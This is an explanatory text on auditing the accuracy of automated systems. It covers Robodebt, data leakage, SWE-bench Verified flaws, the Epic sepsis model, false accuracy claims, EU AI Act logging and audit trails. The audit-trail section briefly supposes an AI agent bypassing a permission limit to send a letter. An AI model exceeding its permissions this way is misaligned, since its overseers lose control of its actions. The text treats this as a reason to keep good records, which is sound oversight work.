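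The yearly income in this example is correct to the dollar, so a clerk who checked it against tax papers would have found no error. An auditor can expose the fault by running the rule on people whose fortnightly payslips are available and comparing the debts it produces with what they really owe. Existing records already gave strong reason to doubt the rule. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the official inquiry and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income from them, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Many people had also received benefits for only part of a year.

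That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found in July 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces long extracts from its report, which calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Before Robodebt, staff had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand and could ask employers for details. The new scheme sent 20,000 notices a week and left people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. In the pilots, only about 40 percent of people had made contact, so the department could have foreseen that the system would average the incomes of most of the rest. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online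 scheme.

The commission also found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned officials in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound. Several tribunal members overturned debts because averaging alone could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and kept the method, even though each ruling was evidence of an error that affected thousands of other people.

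The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. These figures cover every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, so they do not show how many people owed nothing. After several class actions, the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred, found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four. One of the two had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible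 evidence.

Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern the recording of errors. The Commission recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data sources behind measures like Robodebt, and that government make the rules and algorithms it uses to automate decisions available to independent experts. An outsider could have found the fault in Robodebt's rule with simple arithmetic, but people who received a debt notice got no explanation of how the department had calculated the debt.

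### Leakage between training and test data

Machine learning models often have no written rules to inspect, so teams rely heavily on testing. They normally hold back some data from training and use it to see how the model performs on new cases. Leakage occurs when the model benefits from information in the test that it won't have in real use, which makes the test result look better than the system's later performance.

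*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts leakage into eight types under three headings. Under the first, the team fails to keep the training and test data apart. It may have no separate test set, leave copies of the same records in both sets, or use the whole dataset to fill in missing values or choose variables. Under the second, the model uses information it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it, which makes the task trivial and doesn't help with a new patient. Under the third, the test data differs from the cases the claim is about. For example, one study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

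Repeated measurements of the same person can easily cause accidental leakage. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, five from each of 200 patients, and puts a random fifth of the scans in the test set. More than 99 percent of the test scans will then come from patients who also have a scan in the training set. The model can score well by recognising a patient's anatomy without learning much about the disease. The hospital should divide the patients, rather than the scans, between the two sets. Even then, the result may apply only to that hospital. Pneumonia models trained on images from one hospital did worse on images from another because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways.

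In the journal version of their study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, which Princeton University hosts, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. They compiled these figures from reviews that were already looking for mistakes, so the totals cannot be used to estimate what share of all research has leakage. They consider their survey a lower bound, since most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

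Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper that claimed this had leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

They propose a "model info sheet", in which researchers must argue in writing that each type of leakage is absent. They report that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in every one of the civil war papers, which nobody could have found by reading the papers alone. Researchers can still make false statements on the sheet, and a reader needs the code and data to check them. A company that buys a model can still ask the seller the same questions about how it separated the training and test data,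 when each input would be available in practice, and where the test cases came from.

### Faulty test sets

A test can also mark right answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real fault in one of 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the fault and writes a repair, and automated tests hidden from the model check whether the repair works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, three engineers to a problem, and removed those they found defective.

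Many defects remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6 percent of the set. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

| Finding | Share of the 138 problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
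| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description did not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faulty problems | 59.4% | 82 |

Many correct repairs failed one narrow test because it required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. In one wide case, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

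The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model often failed them. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. That is still a large share when, as OpenAI notes, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. Checking failures efficiently finds tests that reject good work, but it will rarely find tests that accept bad work, since those problems mostly count as solved. An auditor should therefore also check a random sample of the passes.

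OpenAI also found leakage. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Faulty tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, and nobody can tell from the score alone how large either effect is. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

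### Sensitivity analysis

Once a team knows roughly how wrong its inputs are, it can run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input by a realistic amount, running the system again and seeing which decisions change.

Suppose the city's housing system gives applicants 2 points for each month on the waiting list and 15 for each child, and subtracts 1 point for every $100 of monthly income. Anyone with at least 40 points gets priority. An applicant who has waited 20 months, has one child and earns $1,400 a month scores 40 + 15 − 14 = 41. The data check showed that wrong incomes are typically off by up to $200. If this applicant really earns $1,600, the correct score is 39, which is too low for priority. An applicant with 60 points would still get priority after a $200 correction.

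The city then recalculates the scores of all 5,000 applicants, once with every income $200 higher and once with every income $200 lower. Suppose 300 decisions change in one run or the other. If 5 percent of the incomes are wrong, the likely number of wrong decisions caused by income errors is at most about 15. The city doesn't know which ones they are, so it makes sense to check the incomes of all 300 applicants. It should also test combinations of errors, since an applicant's income and waiting time can both be wrong.

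The team must vary its assumptions as well as its data. In the Robodebt example, raising the yearly income by 1 percent adds A$7.50 to each fortnight and changes the debt of A$3,900 by only about A$49, so the system would look stable. If the team instead drops the assumption that earnings were spread evenly over the year and assigns the income to the fortnights when the person worked, the debt falls to zero.

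### The error register

An error register is an up-to-date list of a system's known sources of error. It gives the size and consequence of each, the person who must deal with it, and the remedy. The register follows the 2016 accuracy principle's instruction to "log" errors, and it collects results otherwise spread across test reports, complaint files and emails. The imaginary city's register might look like this, except that it would give the names of the people responsible instead of their job titles.

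| Source of error | Size | Consequence | Owner | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong incomes in the household file | 20 of 400 records; 5% (range 3.3–7.6%) | Applicants rank too high or too low | Records manager | Applicants confirm their income before each ranking; new sample every year |
| Wrong incomes for self-employed people | 18 of 100 records in a separate sample; 18% (range 12–27%) | This group's rankings are much less reliable | Records manager | Staff check every such file against recent accounts |
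| System divides yearly income by 12 | Not yet measured | Seasonal workers seem to have income in months without work | Housing policy manager | Compare with payslips of 200 applicants by 31 January; no automatic refusals until then |
| Scores close to the cut-off | 300 of 5,000 decisions change if income is out by $200 | A small data error can cost a family its priority | Allocations manager | Caseworker checks these incomes before a decision |
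| Staff overlook wrong rankings | Staff missed 30 of 50 planted errors | Errors reach applicants despite human review | Allocations manager | More time for each file; repeat the exercise in six months |

The city should list the error in the third row even though it has no figure. If the city waited for a measurement, the register would leave out the error most like Robodebt's. The deadline and the temporary ban on automatic refusals limit the harm until somebody has measured the error.

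When a complaint, an appeal or a supplier's update reveals a new source of error, the owner should add it to the register and check how many other cases it affects. If a seasonal worker's appeal reveals an error, for instance, the city should look for every applicant with irregular earnings. After a remedy, the owner should measure the error again and keep the old figure beside the new one, with the date and system version, so that a later owner can tell whether the error has come back.

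## Measuring accuracy and stating it truthfully

An error register is written for the people who run a system. Buyers and the public usually get a single percentage instead, which can be correct and still badly mislead them.

### Accuracy and base rates

Suppose a city uses software to look for overpayments in 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 contain one. The software flags 90 percent of the claims with an overpayment (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95 percent of the claims without one (its specificity).

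| | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy in the narrow statistical sense is the share of all cases that a system judges correctly, here (180 + 9,310) ÷ 10,000, or 94.9 percent. A rule that never flags anything would score higher, at 98 percent, because it would be right about 9,800 claims, but it would find no overpayments. Only 180 of the software's 670 flags are correct, a share of 27 percent, which is called its positive predictive value. The other 490 flags fall on people whom the city paid correctly.

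Most of the flags are wrong because the base rate, the share of claims that are faulty, is only 2 percent. The software wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,800 sound claims, or 490, and correctly flags 90 percent of the 200 faulty ones, or 180. If the vendor tested the same software on 5,000 claims of each kind, it would make 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95 percent of its flags would be right, even though its accuracy would fall to 92.5 percent. A buyer who sees only the vendor's 95 percent figure will get many more false flags than expected.

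Each measure helps with a different decision. The city can use sensitivity to estimate how many overpayments it will miss, and so decide whether it needs another way to find them. Specificity shows what share of correctly paid people will face a needless check. A manager can use the positive predictive value to judge how much staff time the flags will waste, and whether a flag alone could justify a letter demanding money. A value of 27 percent is plainly too low to justify one. Overall accuracy treats a missed overpayment and a false flag as equally bad, which they rarely are.

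All these figures also depend on a cut-off. The software gives each claim a score, and the city decides how high a score must be to raise a flag. A lower cut-off finds more overpayments and produces more false flags. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over every possible cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen claim with an overpayment scores higher than a randomly chosen claim without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing two products before anybody has chosen a cut-off, but it doesn't show how many of the city's flags will be right.

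### Calibration, uncertainty and groups

Some systems give each case a risk instead of raising a flag. Such a system is well calibrated if about 20 percent of the cases it rates at 20 percent risk turn out positive, and likewise at other levels. Suppose the software gives 300 claims a 20 percent risk, and caseworkers find overpayments in 30 of them instead of the expected 60. The stated risk is twice what it should be. The ranking may still be excellent, because halving every risk would change neither the order of the claims nor the AUC. Calibration matters when someone acts on the number itself, such as by checking every claim with a risk above 15 percent. If the city only has time to check the 500 riskiest claims, a good ranking is enough.

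Confidence intervals help the city decide whether it has enough evidence to launch the software or choose it over another product. The city tested 10,000 claims, but sensitivity is calculated only from the 200 that had an overpayment. The software found 180 of these, so the Wilson formula gives a range of about 85 to 93 percent for its sensitivity. If a rival product found 174 of 200 similar overpayments, or 87 percent, the city could not conclude that the rival was worse.

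The city also needs error rates for each group before it uses the software on everyone. Suppose 160 of the overpayments went to employees and 40 to self-employed people. The software finds 152 of the overpayments to employees (95 percent, range 90–97) and 28 of those to self-employed people (70 percent, range 55–82). This difference isn't visible in the overall rate of 90 percent. It wouldn't be visible in an impact ratio either, because that compares how often each group is selected and doesn't count errors. The city might have staff review every self-employed claim until the software improves.

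An accuracy report should also compare false flags between groups, but two reasonable measures of them can conflict. Suppose software that flags claims as overpaid has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups, but overpayments occur in 2 percent of one group's claims and 10 percent of the other's. The share of flags that are correct could then be 27 percent in the first group and 67 percent in the second. The software is equally likely to flag correctly paid people in both groups, but its flags are wrong much more often in the first. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more for the software's purpose and state that choice.

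These figures are useful only if the test measures the quality that the developer claims. The test set may contain wrong answers, as SWE-bench Verified did, or the test may use the wrong cases or the wrong definition of success. For example, if caseworkers check only the flagged claims, they can calculate how many flags were right but can't tell how many overpayments the software missed. A buyer should check that the test measures the claimed quality before comparing percentages.

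### What a hallucination rate counts

Error rates are harder to define for language models because the models can decline to answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 factual questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its "hallucination rate", roughly how often it states something false, could be 20% (of all questions), 25% (of the questions it answered) or 50% (of the questions it didn't answer correctly).

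| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| Questions the model answered | 20 ÷ 80 | 25% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 20 ÷ 40 | 50% |

A user who wants to know how often a question will get a false answer needs the first rate. A user deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the second. The third measures how well the model avoids answering when it doesn't know.

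The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the third. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong, partly right and declined answers. The test has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's methodology. On 17 November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate on the benchmark's page, 4 percent.

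The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including any it left unanswered. Astra's 59 percent is therefore not the share of its answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the benchmark, 79 percent, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12 percent of all the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 21 percent it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57 percent.

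A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that is unlikely to know more than Astra, has the third-lowest rate on the page, at 8 percent. Learning can even make a model's rate worse. If the model in the example learned the answers to the 20 questions it used to decline, it would get 80 right and still get 20 wrong, but its rate would rise from 50 to 100 percent.

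The measure still has a good purpose. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that many tests reward a model for guessing when it is unsure, so their index penalises wrong guesses but not abstentions. They picked questions that leading models find hard and test what a model can recall without search tools, so a chatbot that searches a city's web pages to answer routine questions will probably have a very different rate.

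Changes to the test also make it hard to compare results over time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Version 1.1, from October, dropped questions that had become too easy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 percent was measured on the new version, so it doesn't show that this model guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

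### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In Epic's own tests, the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known external validation (a test by people other than the developer, on their own data) in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 past hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7 percent of which involved sepsis, and found that the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67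 percent. Only 843 of the flags, or 12 percent, were right. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that calibration was also poor and that Epic disputed the study.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had used the codes that hospitals enter for billing, while the Michigan team used clinical signs and their timing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but billing codes are too rough a guide to sepsis and miss what matters to hospitals and patients. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging the patients they already suspect have one. This resembles the leakage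 in the study that predicted high blood pressure from the drugs patients took for it.

External tests of the same model at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version's training uses a clinical definition of sepsis and each hospital's own data.

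The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, after each system had tuned and deployed it. For comparison, they set the cut-off in each system so that the model found 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
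|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flags that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

At the same sensitivity, 7 to 14 percent of the first version's flags were correct, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, are much closer to the outside results than its figures for the first version were. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

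The table also shows the effect of the base rate. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flags were right than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The confidence intervals for the AUC are narrow, 0.81 to 0.83 in Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth, so chance can't explain the gap between them. The intervals account only for sampling error, and the AUC at a fifth hospital could easily fall outside all four. That hospital also couldn't safely copy another's cut-off. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37 instead of 14, the model would have found fewer than 60 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

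The exclusions make the 60 percent look better than it is. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so, on Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. Out of every 100 sepsis cases in Michigan, about 30 had no reliable score in time. The model found 60 percent of the remaining 70, or about 42 of the original 100.

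How the researchers define an alert also matters. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Over a whole hospital stay, the figure is 4 to 8, which may be acceptable for putting a patient on a watch list but is less useful to a nurse deciding whom to see now.

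Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the model's AUCs across groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. A hospital would also want to know how many cases the model misses in each group at the hospital's chosen cut-off. The doctors could see the alerts during the study, which may have led them to order more of the tests and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis depends on. That would make the model look more accurate, although the overall sepsis rate did not change noticeably. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

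### False accuracy claims

No authority in the Epic case had to decide whether the developer's figures were misleading. Regulators in the United States can challenge such figures under consumer protection law, and two have done so.

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. It claimed the tool was over 98 percent accurate "across all types of text" from programs like ChatGPT, according to a Federal Register (2025) notice. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. Tossing a coin would score about 50 percent if half the test texts came from AI. Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained or tuned only for academic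 writing. Even if the 98 percent figure had been right for academic text, someone checking a blog could not have relied on it.

The final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, bans Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. This timing requirement is the more useful part, since a company can't advertise a figure first and look for support later. Workado must also keep the evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. Because Workado settled, no court ruled on the figures. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard for such evidence about AI is still developing, but will probably include information about testing and training.

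The Texas case has a claimed figure but no tested one to compare it with. Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent. It also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. Attorney General Ken Paxton considered the claims likely inaccurate, and his office announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately.

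A hospital could not know what the company was promising without the denominator. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so one severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors. If the rate instead counted separate statements, and each summary had 50, it would mean about 2,700. Confirming such a low rate also takes a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000, a tester would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen items and find no severe errors.

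Under the settlement, the company's advertising must clearly disclose how it defines its metrics, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Alternatively, an outside auditor can substantiate the claims, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas may end it after one. It does not establish whether the original claim was true or protect buyers at other companies.

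### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some of this disclosure before a sale. From December 2027, when the Act's other high-risk duties also take effect, Article 15 will require providers to design high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers will also have to declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

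The article sets no minimum percentage for accuracy. Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says only that the level should suit the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This is sensible, since an error rate that is tolerable for sorting post would be unacceptable for detecting sepsis, but it leaves the provider to make the first judgement. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a gap that these methods would have to close between the Act's legal terms and the language of machine learning research.

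Robustness means that a system copes with errors and faults in itself or its surroundings, for example through a backup. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions, as in the example of the closely watched factory. Cybersecurity includes protection against people who tamper with training data or craft inputs to make the model fail. Robustness and cybersecurity both affect accuracy, because a score from a test without an attack doesn't show how well the system will perform during one.

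The declaration goes into the instructions, which reach the deployer but not necessarily the people the system judges. Article 15 doesn't specify how large a test must be, who should run it or whether the provider must give a range. Article 13 requires some further detail, including, where appropriate, performance for the specific groups on whom the system is intended to be used. A provider that declared only an AUC of 0.92 would give the deployer very little to act on, and a careful deployer should ask for the missing details in the contract.

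### An accuracy statement a reader can check

A developer or deployer can put what a reader needs on one page. For the city's overpayment software, the statement might look like this.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| System, version and settings | Version 3.2; flags claims that score 50 or more |
| Tested use | Choosing claims for a caseworker to review; not tested for automatic decisions |
| Correct answers | Two caseworkers recalculated every claim from payslips, whether or not the software had flagged it |
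| Sample | 10,000 random claims from 2025; testers left out a further 400 because payslips were missing |
| Counts | 180 overpayments found, 20 missed; 490 false flags; 9,310 sound claims left alone |
| Rates and ranges | Finds 90% of overpayments (85–93%); 27% of flags are right (24–30%) |
| Simple comparison | Overall accuracy 94.9%; never flagging anything scores 98% |
| Groups | Finds 152 of 160 overpayments to employees, 28 of 40 to self-employed people |
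| Calibration | Of 300 claims with a stated risk of 20%, 30 had an overpayment; staff must not rely on the stated risk |
| Tester and evidence | City audit office, March 2026; auditors may inspect the test files |
| Next test | March 2027, or before any new version goes into use |

For a chatbot, the counts would cover right, wrong and partly right answers, plus questions it declined to answer, and the statement would include whether the model could search for information during the test. The 400 missing claims should have their own sentence if they come mostly from one group, such as people with casual jobs.

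The counts are the most useful line because a reader can use them to recalculate every percentage and spot any that doesn't fit. Another city can also adapt them to its own base rate. If only 1 percent of its 10,000 claims contain an overpayment, and the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it should expect 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 15 percent of its flags would be right. The city would have to test the software on some of its own claims to check whether sensitivity and specificity do stay the same.

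## Keeping records and auditing internally before release

An organisation can explain an individual decision by an AI system only if it has an audit trail, meaning linked records from which someone can reconstruct the decision and the version of the system behind it. People whom the system turned down often ask what happened months later, when the organisation may have replaced the model and updated the data. An accuracy statement is not enough to explain their case, because it describes how the system performs across thousands of cases.

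### A disputed loan refusal

Suppose a European bank refuses Anna Berg a loan of €10,000 in March 2026. She borrows the money elsewhere, pays €400 more in interest than the bank would have charged, and complains in June. The bank's auditor finds this record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Income €2,600 a month; debts €4,000; two missed payments in the past year |
| Model and configuration version | Model 4.1 with the settings of 12 January; accepts bands A to C |
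| Data version | Credit bureau file of 1 March |
| Output | Band D: refuse |
| Human action | Loan officer opened the case at 14:06 and confirmed the refusal at 14:08, without comment |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02 |
| Later correction | 20 April: the bureau deleted one missed payment, which belonged to another Anna Berg |

The auditor first runs model 4.1 on the original input with the original settings. It returns band D again, which suggests the record includes everything that affected the result. She then changes the number of missed payments from two to one, and the model returns band C, which the bank accepts. The data version shows the wrong entry came from the bureau, not the bank's own files, and the human action shows the officer spent two minutes on the case. Berg lost the loan because of the bureau's mistake, so the bank has good reason to offer it now and to consider paying the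 €400.

Now suppose the record lacks the model version. In March the bank was testing model 4.2 on a random half of its applicants, so the auditor can't tell from the time of the decision which model was used for Berg. Both models put her original application in band D. With the correct data, model 4.1 moves her to band C, but model 4.2 leaves her in band D. The auditor therefore can't determine whether the mistake changed the decision, and the bank can't tell Berg whether it owes her anything. If the same mistake affected 40 other people whom the bank refused that month, the auditor can't settle their cases either.

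A version number is useful only if the bank also keeps a working copy of the old model and its settings. The bank must also copy the input as the system read it, because a link to the customer's file will open the current data. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) adds that records must capture what actually happens, since daily practice often departs from the written procedure. For example, the bank's manual may require officers to examine every refusal carefully, but the bank can check the log to see how long the officer spent on this one.

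### Trails for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a database or an email account. Suppose the bank has an agent that prepares loan applications and uses a second agent to check the applicant's payslips. The second agent reads last year's payslips by mistake, and the first agent sends a refusal. If the log contains only the application and the refusal letter, the auditor can see that the refusal was wrong but not how it happened.

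The trail therefore has to record every tool call, with the exact request, the result and the time. It also has to record the permissions in force at the time and the name of whoever granted them. If the agent was only supposed to draft letters but a letter was sent, the bank has to know whether the agent bypassed the limit or an employee had lifted it. Whenever one agent delegates a step to another, the trail should include the instruction, the result and a shared case number.

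If an employee approved the refusal, the trail should include what the employee saw on the screen, because approving it after reading a one-line summary is different from approving it after reading the payslip. The auditor also can't rely on a rerun, as she did with Berg's application, because a language model may answer the same request differently the second time and the web pages or files it used may have changed.

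*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. The payslip case fits this argument, since each entry in the log could look normal.

### Datasheets, model cards and reviewability

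An auditor also needs documents about the data and the model as a whole. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet for datasets in 2018, based on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Its seven headings are motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. Its nine headings are model details, intended use, factors (such as demographic groups), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats.

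A datasheet for the bank's training data might show that it covers only customers who received a loan, so the model learned nothing about how refused applicants would have repaid. The model card might show that the developer tested the model only on loans below €5,000. Only the audit trail can show the confusion between the two Anna Bergs.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh want records of the whole process, from the decision to buy a system to its effects on people. They call this "reviewability" and take the idea from English administrative law. Courts that review an official's decision generally ask whether the official reached it properly, not whether it was right. They don't need to know how the official's mind works to check that the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Similarly, a reviewer can examine the bank's choice of inputs without being able to explain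 the model.

The framework divides the process into four stages. The bank's records might include the following.

| Stage | Steps | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing impact, procurement | Reasons for automating; contract terms that let the bank demand information from its supplier |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Why the team chose missed payments as an input; options it rejected |
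| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff instructions; audit trails; letters to applicants |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Findings and fixes; who received which records, and when |

Cobbe, Lee and Singh warn that too much information can hide what matters, and they ask for records that are relevant to a particular forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. This is difficult because the bank must guess in advance what a forum will ask, a judgement they leave to each organisation. A bank could start by checking which of last year's complaints it could not have answered from its records.

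### Article 12 and the costs of logging

The AI Act makes some logging compulsory. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise it in use. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, matches these aims to existing tools. These include a log of each prediction, a unique identifier for each dataset, and a run number that a developer can use to reconstruct how a model was produced.

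This article would apply to a new system for judging whether people can repay a loan from December 2027, but it specifies minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a loan system, the provider decides which events are relevant, and the article doesn't explicitly mention the model version.

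Technical standards could fill this gap, but most do not exist yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management.

The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, since a deployer may have deleted the evidence by the time a person complains in the seventh month. Banks must keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. Other deployers would do well to keep theirs until the complaints deadline has passed, and to keep the logs of any disputed case for longer.

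Storing records is cheap for a system like the bank's. At 20 kilobytes per decision, 200,000 decisions a year take up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. If an agent reads 50 megabytes of documents for each application and the bank keeps them all, they take up 10 terabytes a year.

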